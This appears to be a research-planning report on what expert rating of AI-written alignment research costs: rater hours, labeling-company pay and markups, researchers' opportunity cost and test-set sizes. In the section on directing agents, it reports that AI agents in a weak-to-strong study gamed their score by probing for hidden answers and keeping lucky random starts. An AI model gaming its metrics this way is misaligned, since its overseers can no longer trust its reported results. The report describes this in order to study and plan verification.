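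Some things are easier to check in AI-written work. The agents supplied code for every result, and one wrote a single script to reproduce all its results, which many human authors never do. They also listed their limitations at length. A reviewer can reject a bad paper quickly after finding one fatal flaw. Most of the additional time will probably go on papers that look good, since accepting one means ruling out flaws the reviewer hasn't found. Nobody in these studies timed experts on matched human and AI papers, so the amount of additional time is unknown.

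### Hours by type of artifact

The table gives planning figures for one rater reading one artifact, without discussion. The last column shows the total for 100 artifacts with three ratings each.

| Artifact | Hours per rating | Measured or assumed | Basis | Hours for 300 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proposal, about 280 words | 0.1 | Measured, from scheduled sessions | TASTE | 30 |
| Full proposal, 900–1,200 words | 0.5 | Measured, self-reported | *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* | 150 |
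| Experiment report, about four pages, with code to inspect | 0.9 | Measured, self-reported | Si and colleagues | 270 |
| Full paper | 4 (range 2–6) | Assumed, from journal surveys and a conference working figure | LeBlanc and colleagues, Aczel and colleagues, Arbuzov and colleagues | 1,200 |
| Full paper with code re-run | 12 (range 8–24) | Assumed | Four hours of reading and eight with the code | 3,600 |

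The last row is the least certain. It allows one working day to get the code running, repeat the main experiment at a reduced scale and compare the results, not counting time spent waiting for the machine. Conference reviewing is little help here, because ICLR does not re-run the experiments in its submissions. Kirgis and colleagues write of "days", so 12 hours could be too low. But agents are getting better at reproducing published results, and if one can do the re-run, the expert may only have to examine the discrepancies.

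The first two rows already reflect AI-written text, because AI wrote all of TASTE's proposals and most of those in the first NLP study. The other figures come from human-written work. For AI-written reports and papers, adding 50% would be a reasonable allowance until the team has its own data, but the 50% is a guess.

A small pilot can replace most of these assumptions. The number of timed ratings needed to estimate the mean to within a given margin, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

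n = (1.96 × standard deviation / (margin × mean))²

In the first NLP study, the mean rating time was 31.7 minutes, with a standard deviation of 16.8. Estimating the mean to within 20% would take 27 ratings, or about 14 hours. The ratings should come from several people, because 27 from one rater would mostly measure how fast that person reads. If full papers take four hours each and have the same relative spread, 27 ratings would take about 108 hours, so a team might accept a margin of 40%, which requires only seven ratings and 28 hours.

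## What labeling companies pay and charge for PhD-level raters

Prices for an hour of a rater's time are easiest to find at labeling companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. An AI lab tells one of these companies what it wants people to judge or write, and the company hires independent contractors to do it.

### Who buys, and how many people work

Labeling companies' largest customers are the companies that build the leading models. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information also reports that Handshake, which started as a job site for college graduates, now brings in nearly $1 billion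 a year from AI training, up from $10 million or less a year earlier. An alignment team that needs a few hundred rater-hours is an unusual customer in this market, and it may be looking for the same machine-learning PhDs as OpenAI or Google.

The size of a company's network is a poor guide to how many people it can supply. Foody, who runs Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company has more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But Mercor's home page lists payouts of more than $4 million a day, which would be about 80 cents a day per expert.

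Two Mercor employees, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), say in *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million* that Mercor pays over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors. That averages about $470 each, or five hours' work at $95 an hour. Five hours a week was also the high value in the earlier estimate of how much time alignment researchers would give. People who sign up for contract work are probably more available than researchers with full-time jobs, so five hours still looks optimistic for a panel of researchers.

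Labeling companies also keep lists of people to call on when a project begins, such as Mercor's *Machine Learning Expert* list. People who join may wait from a week to several months for an invitation.

### What raters receive

The closest match to rating AI-written alignment research is Mercor's *AI Research Scientist*, a listing for people to evaluate machine-learning research. They judge whether papers are sound and novel, check the reported results against code and logs, and search for earlier work. Mercor asks for a strong background in machine learning but no knowledge of alignment. Its *ML Research PhD Experts (ICML / NeurIPS / ICLR Publications)* listing is stricter, requiring a PhD and at least one main-conference paper at one of those venues. The preferred topics for that listing include recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) but not alignment.

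Listings with "safety" in the title are mostly for work other than judging alignment research. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* is for people who write prompts that make models misbehave, and alignment experience is only a preferred qualification. Its *AI Evaluation* listing is for annotators who mark biased or harmful outputs, although it names "AI Safety Fellow" as a suitable past job. Its *Chemistry Expert (PhD) — AI Safety* listing is for chemists. All three jobs are about a model's behaviour, and someone could do them well without being able to judge a research proposal.

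The table compares these with two broader Mercor listings, *PhD Student / Graduate* and *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts*, and includes two of the higher rates in news reports. The physicists' rate is a Bloomberg figure from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the radiologists' rate is from the newsletter Ben's Bites' summary of a Financial Times profile of Mercor.

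| Work | Pay per hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social-science PhDs | $40–45 | Undated | Mercor |
| STEM PhDs | $55–80 | Undated | Mercor |
| AI safety annotators | $47–90 | About August 2025 | Mercor |
| PhD chemists, for AI safety | $65–70 | August 2026 | Mercor |
| AI safety red-teamers | $70–84 | July 2026 | Mercor |
| Machine-learning PhDs with a major conference paper | $60–100 | July 2026 | Mercor |
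| Machine-learning practitioners | $70–120 | October 2026 | Mercor |
| Evaluators of machine-learning research | $105 | December 2025 | Mercor |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Radiologists | Up to $375 | Undated | Ben's Bites |

Other machine-learning research jobs pay in the same range. Mercor's *ML Research Engineer* listing offers $75–90 an hour for attempting open-ended research tasks under a fixed time and computing budget. ByeByeOffice's *AI/ML Research Expert*, a copy of another listing, offers $80–90 an hour for choosing an important open question and proposing ways to make progress on it. Each question takes 8 to 16 hours, so the pay comes to $640–1,440 per question.

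Other companies pay similar amounts for safety testing. Alignerr advertised $40–120 an hour for safety analysts in February 2026, and Handshake AI has offered $40–60 for red-teamers with specialist knowledge. Handshake has also recruited professors and postdocs for the narrower task of judging how well a model understands their own published papers (USC Viterbi, *Handshake Opportunity*, 2026).

Mercor's average pay is harder to determine. Fortune (2026) gave $86 an hour in January, and the Financial Times gave $95. In September, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, reported $111 from Mercor's website and about $125 from Foody. Mercor's home page has since shown $91 as the "average contracted rate", which may be an average over contracts, while some of the other figures may be averages over hours worked. The median of the five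 figures is $95. Mercor's average includes many other professions, so the $60–120 in the listings is a better guide for machine-learning researchers.

### From pay to client price

The client price follows from the contractor's share:

client price = pay / contractor's share of revenue

If contractors receive 60–70% of what clients pay, $95 of pay implies a client price of $136–158.

The range comes from *Mercor*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* gives the same range for "adjacent data labeling models", so it may be an industry estimate rather than a figure from Mercor's accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that on Mercor's first contract, the client paid $500 a week and the engineer received roughly 70% of it. But that was an ordinary programming job, before Mercor moved into AI training.

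Mercor's own payouts offer a rough check. It was paying contractors about $2 million a day in January 2026, and was still describing the amount as "over $2 million" in May:

$2 million × 181 days = $362 million

$362 million / $614 million = 59%

Payouts probably rose during those six months, so the actual share was probably somewhat above 59%. This fits Sacra's range but can't narrow it.

Comparing a day's payouts with annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) is less reliable because revenue has grown quickly. Payouts of $4 million a day come to $1.46 billion a year, which is 73% of Mercor's annualised revenue in June ($2 billion) but 49% of Sacra's estimate for the end of October ($3 billion).

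The table applies the 60–70% range to several rates of pay. The last column gives the price of rating one full paper, assuming it takes four hours.

| Pay per hour | Client price if contractors get 70% | Client price if contractors get 60% | One four-hour rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $86 | $100 | $340–400 |
| $95 | $136 | $158 | $540–630 |
| $105 | $150 | $175 | $600–700 |
| $120 | $171 | $200 | $690–800 |

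These prices assume that every client pays the average markup. A laboratory that orders thousands of hours can probably negotiate a lower price than a team that wants ten unusual specialists for nine hours each. The company has to recruit and vet those ten people whether they work nine hours or 900, so a small client should ask for a quote before relying on the table.

### Why rates differ

A listing's title can be a poor guide to its pay. Mercor's *AI Safety Expert* listing offered $20–22 an hour for red-teaming in English and Marathi, less than a third of what the AI safety chemists could earn. Where the contractors live and what other jobs they could get probably explain much of the difference.

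Rates for the same work can also change quickly. In July 2026, Mercor marked its *ML Research PhD Experts* listing as urgent and offered $60–100. In August, a Canadian job board listed Mercor's *ML Research Scientist* role, which had the same requirements, at $110–145. The board doesn't state a currency, so the higher figures could be in Canadian dollars.

Mercor's referral bonuses suggest otherwise. On four other listings, the maximum bonus is four times the top hourly rate, to the nearest $10. For example, it is $180 for humanities PhDs, whose top rate is $45, and $320 for STEM PhDs, whose top rate is $80. The urgent listing offers $580, which is four times $145. Mercor therefore seems to have offered both ranges in US dollars at different times, but it isn't clear which came first. If the lower range is newer, Mercor cut the top rate by about 31%. If the higher range is newer, Mercor may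 not have found enough researchers at $100. Either way, a single listing is weak evidence of what these researchers will cost next month.

It also matters whether raters are paid per paper or by the hour. Suppose a team expects a paper to take four hours and pays a flat $420, or $105 an hour. If the paper was written by an AI and takes 50% longer to check, the rater earns $70 an hour and has a reason to stop early. Under hourly pay, the client pays for the extra time but has to trust that the rater is working. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman said the software helps stop them from using AI to critique AI, and that the company had caught some of them doing it.

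Unpaid time lowers what a rater really earns:

effective pay = advertised pay × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A rater who spends two unpaid hours on applications and tests, then works nine hours at $95, earns about $78 an hour. Over 100 paid hours, the same two unpaid hours lower the rate only to $93. Short projects therefore need to pay more per hour or pay for screening to match longer ones. Under the STEM listing, Mercor pays for up to an hour of screening and onboarding, but only for people it hires. Mercor's help pages also describe paid work trials. Even so, Dagens PS found repeated complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work.

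Gaps between projects have a similar effect. Mercor's contracts allow it to shorten a project or end it early, and people on its standing lists don't know when their next project will come. The gaps matter little to a researcher who rates proposals in the evenings, but someone who depends on the income would need a higher rate to make up for the idle weeks.

### Disputes over pay and data

Some contractors say they received much less than they expected. Dagens PS, citing Fast Company, describes a worker whose account was closed over alleged cheating, which the worker denied, with $3,000 of work unpaid. It also cites a report by the Finnish public broadcaster Yle about a company that recruited Swedish-speaking annotators by promising at least €26 an hour. Workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. These individual complaints can't show how often contractors lose pay.

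Mistakes in record-keeping can also cost contractors money. Brazeal and Shimozawa say that project leads recorded some completed tasks in spreadsheets and issued the bonuses by hand, so they could forget a bonus or mistype an amount. They say that Mercor's platform now permanently records who approved each bonus and why.

Contractor status also creates a legal risk. If a court found that raters were employees, the company might owe them overtime or benefits, and could pass some of that cost on to its clients. Control over how people work is often important in such cases, so requirements such as time-tracking software could be cited as evidence of employment.

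Sacra reports that hackers broke into Mercor's systems and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal information, and Meta paused all work with Mercor while it investigated. Sacra also cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors. Mercor says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that they cost customers nothing. A team that plans to send unpublished alignment research to outside raters should ask what the labeling company stores and who can read it.

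### Paying evaluators directly

A team can avoid the markup by finding and paying evaluators itself, as The Unjournal does for working papers in economics and social science. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that its paid evaluators rate each paper on seven criteria, give a range they are 90% confident in for each rating, predict what level of journal the paper belongs in, and write a critique. The Unjournal publishes the results, which may encourage evaluators to be careful. Evaluators can also show colleagues a good review they wrote, which they can't do with an anonymous rating job.

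Klotzbücher and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could do the same job by giving GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, 60 papers and the evaluators' rubric. Its ratings of overall quality matched the evaluators' about as well as the evaluators' ratings matched one another's, which is a fairly low bar because the evaluators often disagreed. The model also used too narrow a part of the scale and missed some problems that experts raised. But Klotzbücher and colleagues mention an open-source tool that writes detailed critiques for roughly $4 a paper, compared with $600–700 for four hours of an evaluator's time through a labeling company. A team paying for expert ratings should probably collect AI ratings of the same artifacts too, to see what the experts add for the extra money.

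Employers who hire directly do not always pay more than labeling companies. *Opportunities Board*, a jobs page for people interested in effective altruism, advertised part-time research on AI safety and governance at $50 an hour. Hwang and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $31. People may accept less for work they find important or interesting, or that helps their careers. A project that rates alignment research for a safety organisation may benefit from this, though probably less so after the first few hours, when the novelty has worn off.

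Whether direct hiring saves money depends on how much staff time it takes. When a rater is paid $105 an hour, the labeling company's share is $45–70 an hour, or $4,050–6,300 for a panel of TASTE's size (90 rater-hours). If the team's own staff cost $100 an hour, hiring directly is cheaper only if they spend less than about 40 to 63 hours on recruitment, contracts and payments. For 1,200 rater-hours, the limit rises to 540 to 840 hours, so a large project can more easily afford its own recruiter. Direct hiring also lets the team approach specific researchers who would not answer a Mercor advertisement.

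### What the market rate does not establish

The listings show what companies offer a PhD holder or an experienced practitioner in some field, but not how many people accept. None of the listings above requires experience in alignment research, so a planner who budgets $105 an hour for raters of alignment papers is assuming that someone who can judge a proposal about deceptive models costs the same as someone who can judge an ordinary machine-learning paper.

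There are reasons to doubt this. According to Dagens PS, Foody says that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. His company benefits when experts seem scarce, but if he is even partly right, the advertised rates are too low to attract everyone the laboratories want. The shortage could be worse in a small field such as AI control, where only a few dozen people may be suitable. Many of them have well-paid jobs at AI companies, and some may not be allowed to do outside work for a competitor, whatever it pays.

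A team can test how the supply responds to pay by offering different rates to similar people. Suppose it approaches 40 alignment researchers and randomly offers half of them $100 an hour and the other half $200. The first group agrees to 20 hours a week in total and the second to 30. Getting those ten additional hours from a group means paying the higher rate for all 30:

(30 × $200 − 20 × $100) / (30 − 20) = $400 per additional hour

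The average price is $200, but each additional hour costs $400, because the people who would have worked for $100 now also receive $200. Paying people different rates for the same work would reduce the cost, but raters in a small field are likely to tell each other what they are paid. With 20 people in each group, one or two enthusiasts could account for the whole difference in hours, so the team should check whether the extra hours came from several people before raising everyone's pay.

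## Pricing the research that senior raters do not do

A team that pays a senior alignment researcher $100 an hour to rate proposals may be displacing research worth several times as much. The team needs to estimate that value to decide how many hours of rating to ask for.

### How to split a researcher's week

Suppose a laboratory employs a researcher for 40 hours a week and can ask her to spend h of them rating. She gives up her least useful research first, so each hour she moves to rating costs more than the one before. She also rates the most informative artifacts first, so each hour of rating adds less than the one before. With invented numbers:

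value of the last research hour given up = $300 + $50 × h

value of the last rating hour gained = $1,000 − $90 × h

Moving another hour from research to rating is worthwhile as long as the hour is worth more in rating. At h = 5, an hour is worth $550 in either use, so five hours of rating is the best split. An extra hour of the researcher's time that week would be worth about $550 to the laboratory, whether she spent it on research or on rating. This is the shadow price of a rater-hour, meaning the value of one more hour when hours are limited, whatever the rater is paid.

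If the laboratory ignores the lost research and treats rating as costing $100 an hour, it will keep adding hours until the last one is worth only $100, which happens at ten hours. The first five hours produce ratings worth $3,875 and displace research worth $2,125, for a gain of $1,750. The next five produce ratings worth $1,625 and displace research worth $3,375, for a loss of $1,750 that cancels the gain.

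In many markets, a gap this large between the value of an hour's work and its price would attract more workers until it closed. In alignment, that takes years because experienced researchers are scarce and slow to train. Pay also reflects what researchers could earn elsewhere, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who do not pay for the research.

The shadow price matters less when the rating displaces something other than research:

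research lost per rater-hour = share of the hour taken from research × value of a research hour

If an outside rater works in the evenings and only a fifth of that time comes out of her research, then at $550 per hour of research, each hour of rating displaces $110 worth. When a laboratory's own staff rate during working hours, nearly all of that time comes out of their research.

### What senior researchers earn

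Nobody can observe the value of a research hour directly, but pay is a starting point for estimating it, because an employer presumably expects to get at least that much in return. A pay package of $1 million a year over 1,800 working hours comes to about $556 an hour.

Company accounts are the best evidence of what people at the leading AI companies are paid. OpenAI's UK subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) gives the average as $3.1 million, of which about $1.06 million was salary and $2 million was shares. The average a year earlier was about $1.47 million. The London office also has sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, who probably earn less than the researchers.

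That office may not be typical of OpenAI. Stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million, excluding salaries, for the company's roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is about $322,000 per employee for the quarter, or $1.29 million a year. Nearly two-thirds of the spending was stock.

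Even this is too low, because Anthropic will not record the cost of its restricted stock until it completes its public offering. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that $23.7 billion of this cost would remain to be recorded over an average of 2.1 years. Divided among 5,300 people, that would add very roughly $2 million per person per year. The true amount per employee is probably smaller, because some of the stock belongs to people who are not employees.

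Base salaries are much lower than these totals. According to dev.ua, which cites Business Insider, US government filings list OpenAI researchers' salaries at $245,000–685,000 before stock and bonuses.

Non-profits pay less overall, but their salaries seem to be rising quickly. In April 2025, METR advertised $158,000–276,000. Its March 2026 listing for a research job offered $250,000–450,000 and said that exceptional researchers might get much more. Another 2026 listing, for *Member of Technical Staff*, offered $286,000–503,000. The midpoint of this highest range is 82% above that of the 2025 range, although the jobs may not be equally senior.

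Government researchers earn even less. ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a copy of a listing from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a pay range of £65,000–145,000. The institute pays a base salary plus a technical allowance, and contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension. At the top grade, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The pension contribution brings the total to about £165,000, or $221,000 at $1.34 to the pound. A copy of another of the institute's listings, on Tech Nation's jobs board, offered at least £105,000 for a manager of alignment research.

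| Employer and group | Amount per year | Per hour, over 1,800 hours | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, top grade | $221,000 | $123 | Salary, allowance and pension |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | $159–279 | Advertised base salary |
| OpenAI, researchers in US filings | $245,000–685,000 | $136–381 | Base salary |
| Anthropic, average employee | $1.29 million | $717 | Reported staff cost, without restricted stock |
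| OpenAI UK, average employee | $3.1 million | $1,722 | Salary, shares and benefits |

The same annual pay works out to less per hour for people who work longer hours. Infobae gives $1,340 an hour for the OpenAI package, which implies a working year of about 2,300 hours.

### Offers during the 2025 bidding

Much larger sums appeared in the news in 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its new superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in annual pay, according to Fortune (2025). Altman was describing a competitor's offers, and according to Infobae, he also said nobody had yet accepted them.

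Meta disputed his account. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total compensation, but no signing bonus of that size. He said only a few leadership roles commanded such a premium. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026) adds that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making large offers and called them cheap compared with the value the companies were creating.

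The largest pay packages are still known only from press reports. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, would receive $200 million over several years. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the top offers at $300 million over four years, or about $41,700 an hour, but these offers could include compensation for stock that people gave up by leaving their previous employer. A few such packages would badly distort an average for alignment researchers.

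Fortune's figures for ordinary research scientists at Meta are more useful. Their base pay ranged from $305,000 to $581,000, with a median of about $400,000, and stock and bonuses could bring total pay to two or three times the base. The median scientist would then earn $800,000 to $1.2 million, so the $1 million in the earlier calculation is reasonable for a well-paid researcher whose pay did not make headlines.

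By a count that 宁明亮 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so the bidding has not left it with more researchers. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, so its researchers' median tenure of 0.8 years is unsurprising. Pay has nonetheless stayed high. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock compensation in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, although part of the rise comes from having more employees.

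### Where pay misprices alignment research

Companies pay for commercial value, so a person's pay can far exceed the value of the alignment research they would otherwise do. 宁明亮 argues that the top packages depend on how much a company would lose if a competitor hired the person. Someone who prevents a failed training run can save the company a lot of money on computing, while a researcher who studies whether models deceive their users may save it nothing, even if that work is more important for safety.

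Pay can also understate the value of a researcher's time, because many people accept less money to work on alignment. Suppose a researcher could earn Anthropic's average of $1.29 million but takes a job at METR for $400,000. She earns $222 an hour but has given up $717 an hour. If she chose METR only because she thinks the research is worth it, $717 is the better estimate of how she values her time. But she may also like METR's independence or its working hours, and many people at non-profits have no such offer to turn down.

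Her salary also leaves out the people and equipment waiting for her. Imagine that she supervises three projects like those in Anthropic's fellowship, each with one fellow and $15,000 of computing a month. Over a 150-hour working month, the computing costs $100 an hour per project. If an hour of rating delays her advice enough to hold up each project for half an hour, and a fellow's time is worth $100 an hour, the additional loss is:

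3 projects × 0.5 hours × ($100 computing + $100 fellow's time) = $300

The hour now costs $856, including $556 for her own time. The computing is lost only if the team has reserved machines that sit idle. A team that pays only for the computing it uses can run the same experiments later, and a fellow with a second task will lose less than half an hour.

Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and there is no good way to tell which are larger. $556 an hour is a defensible central value for a researcher at a leading company, but it is worth checking whether the plan still makes sense at $200 and at $1,700. A plan that makes sense only near $200 probably shouldn't use senior researchers' working hours.

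### What organisations say a hire is worth

Surveys avoid some of the problems with using pay as a measure by asking organisations directly how much they value their staff. In *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked leaders in that community how much in donations they would give up to keep their most recent hires for three years. Some put the figure for a senior hire above $10 million, or about $1,850 for each working hour. The median for a junior hire was $250,000, and about a third of the answers were above $500,000. In the organisation's *2018 talent gaps survey*, half of the leaders said they would have given up two suitable hires in two years' time to keep their latest one, so they evidently placed a high value on having someone now.

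A more recent survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, produced lower figures for senior staff. It asked leaders to compare making a hire with leaving the post empty, and the average value was $1,450,000 for a senior hire and $272,222 for a junior one. The senior figure comes to $806 an hour if the benefit lasts one year and $269 if it lasts three.

The same leaders valued their first choice for a senior post at only $455,278 more than their second choice, or $253 an hour over one year. This is the better figure if a rating project hires someone permanently and the previous employer can fill the vacancy. It is less relevant to a researcher who spends a few hours a week rating, because her employer can't hire a replacement for those hours.

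These are weak estimates for alignment research. Only 25 people answered the main survey, at a forum where the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions. The skills they valued most included leadership, management, policy expertise and public engagement. Respondents also didn't have to give up any money, and a leader with plenty of funding can easily name a large sum. This weakens the estimates somewhat, but money was still worth something to the organisations, which said they could productively use a median of $5 million more over the next year.

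### When one researcher directs many agents

AI agents can cheaply replace some of a researcher's work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

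Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a total of 800 agent-hours. Their computing and model usage cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, their 112 hours would be worth about $62,000 at $556 an hour. The $22 excludes the considerable effort people put into building the problem and its tests.

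The opportunity cost of rating may be falling for this kind of crisp research, because a laboratory can give agents the work a rater would otherwise have done, such as tuning a method against a fixed score. Wen and colleagues say that each hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment.

Directing the agents, on the other hand, may be worth more than the research she used to do. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, the group improved much faster than when all nine chose for themselves. Suppose an hour of a researcher's direction is enough for 20 agent-hours, and each agent-hour costs $22 and produces research worth $50:

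20 × ($50 − $22) = $560 per hour of direction

If each hour of direction guides 100 agent-hours, its value rises to $2,800. Both the $50 and the number of agents are assumptions, but the calculation shows how quickly the value of a senior researcher's hour could exceed their pay.

The agents' scores are a poor guide to how much research the $50 buys. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether their score rose, to find the hidden correct answers. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, one worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.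 An agent-hour with a high score may therefore produce very little usable research until somebody checks the work.

Checking could become the scarcest work. Suppose agents produce 100 results a week, each result takes two expert hours to check, and the laboratory has 80 hours for checking. It can check 40 results and leaves 60 unchecked. If a researcher spends another hour helping the agents produce results, she adds to the unchecked results, whereas an hour of checking completes half of another check. If a useful checked result is worth $2,000 and a quarter of the results are useful, her hour of checking is worth $250, while an hour of producing more results is worth almost nothing.

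In that situation, a rater-hour has a high shadow price and displaces hardly any research, so the laboratory should keep moving people into checking until the backlog shrinks. But this doesn't justify every rating plan. An expert who writes preference labels to train a reward model isn't checking the results the laboratory wants to use this week, so the opportunity cost of her labels is the $250 of checking she didn't do.

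How close laboratories are to this point probably depends on the type of research. Wen and colleagues say they spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. But their problem had a numerical score. Grading the more open-ended agent papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study took days, even for researchers who had already worked on the same questions.

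Anthropic says its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing AI work and less time writing code, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In April 2026, the value of the company's internal Claude usage first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock. Anthropic calculated that value at the prices it charges customers, not at its own costs, and heavy usage doesn't necessarily mean valuable output. Still, when each employee directs this much computing, an hour away from that work could be expensive.

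### Why a day a week costs more than an hour

A single hourly value also doesn't account for how many hours a researcher loses each week. She can usually find one hour for rating by skipping a seminar or some optional reading, but if she gives up a whole day every week, she may have to drop a project.

A hypothetical researcher has three projects that each need 12 hours a week, plus four flexible hours. Each project produces $7,200 of value in a week if it gets its 12 hours and nothing if it gets fewer. A flexible hour is worth $100. Her 40 hours are therefore worth $22,000, or an average of $550 each, which is close to the hourly value of a $1 million package.

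| Hours of rating per week | What she gives up | Value lost | Loss per rater-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One flexible hour | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | All four flexible hours | $400 | $100 |
| 8 | One project, but she gains four flexible hours | $6,800 | $850 |
| 16 | One project and all four flexible hours | $7,600 | $475 |

The rater's first four hours of rating displace research worth far less per hour than her average. Going to eight hours displaces research worth far more per hour, because she has to drop a 12-hour project to free up four hours. After that, further hours of rating again displace little of value. So when research comes in projects, a team can't simply look for the point where the last hour of rating and the last hour of research are worth the same. It has to compare the total value of each possible schedule for the week.

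Real projects seldom stop completely when they lose an hour, and a colleague can sometimes take over, so the jump will usually be smaller than this. But the pattern still matters for recruitment. If a plan needs 80 rater-hours a week, using 20 people for four hours each would lose $8,000 of research. Using ten people for eight hours each would lose $68,000, and using five for 16 hours each would lose $38,000. A subfield may not have 20 qualified people willing to take part. If it doesn't, five people rating two days a week may be a better choice than ten rating one.

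Short interruptions add a separate cost. Suppose a researcher needs 15 minutes to get back into her own work after each rating session. At TASTE's solo pace of six minutes per short proposal, rating ten proposals at ten different times would take 3.5 hours of her week, compared with 1.25 hours in one sitting. At $556 an hour, the difference is about $1,250. The actual recovery time will vary from person to person, but batching the ratings costs the team very little.

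Scheduling can also reduce how much research rating displaces. An hour of rating in the week before a paper deadline may displace an experiment that the researcher can't run later, while an hour in the week after may displace almost nothing. A team that lets raters choose their weeks will probably displace less research than one that asks for the same hours every week. After the first month, the team can also ask each rater what she would have been doing instead.

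## Estimating how many labels are needed

A team can use a standard formula to calculate how many labels it needs to test a model. There is no such formula for training, so the team has to start from the size of the datasets that earlier projects used and adjust for how often its own raters disagree. It may also have to buy labels more than once, because a model can learn to exploit an old set and raters can change their minds.

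### The size of a test set

Suppose a test has n independent pairs of proposals, and a model picks the better one with probability p. In about 95% of such tests, the measured accuracy will fall within a margin m of p, where

m = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Rearranging gives the number of pairs for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Planners usually set p to 0.5, the value that requires the most pairs. A margin of three percentage points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 pairs. TASTE's 92 pairs give a margin of about ten points.

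| Margin | Pairs needed if accuracy is near 50% | Pairs needed if accuracy is near 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 69 |
| 5 points | 385 | 273 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 756 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,804 |

TASTE used about one rater-hour per pair overall, and nearly five for each pair of proposals on the same question. At those rates, 1,070 pairs would take 1,050 to 5,100 rater-hours. At the middle estimate of 61 rater-hours a week for one subfield, that would take four months to a year and a half.

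Teams often only want to know which of two models is better, and this can take far fewer pairs. Both models take the same test, and only the pairs on which they give different answers help to separate them. If the models differ on a share D of the pairs, and their accuracies differ by d, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

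Comparing two models with accuracies of 70% and 75% takes about 780 labeled pairs if the models give different answers on a quarter of them. Two versions of the same model may differ on only 10% of the pairs, in which case about 310 are enough. Testing the models on separate sets would take about 1,250 pairs for each.

These formulas assume that every pair is independent, but pairs that share a proposal are not, because one misreading can spoil them all. A common approximation for data that come in groups is:

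effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of pairs in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If TASTE's pairs came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the 92 pairs would give only as much information as 51 independent ones, and the margin would be 14 points instead of 10. The real groups overlap in a more complicated way, but Baig and colleagues agree that the shared proposals limit what people can learn from small experiments on the benchmark. Adding new proposals therefore improves a test more than pairing the existing ones in new ways.

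### How much data earlier reward models used

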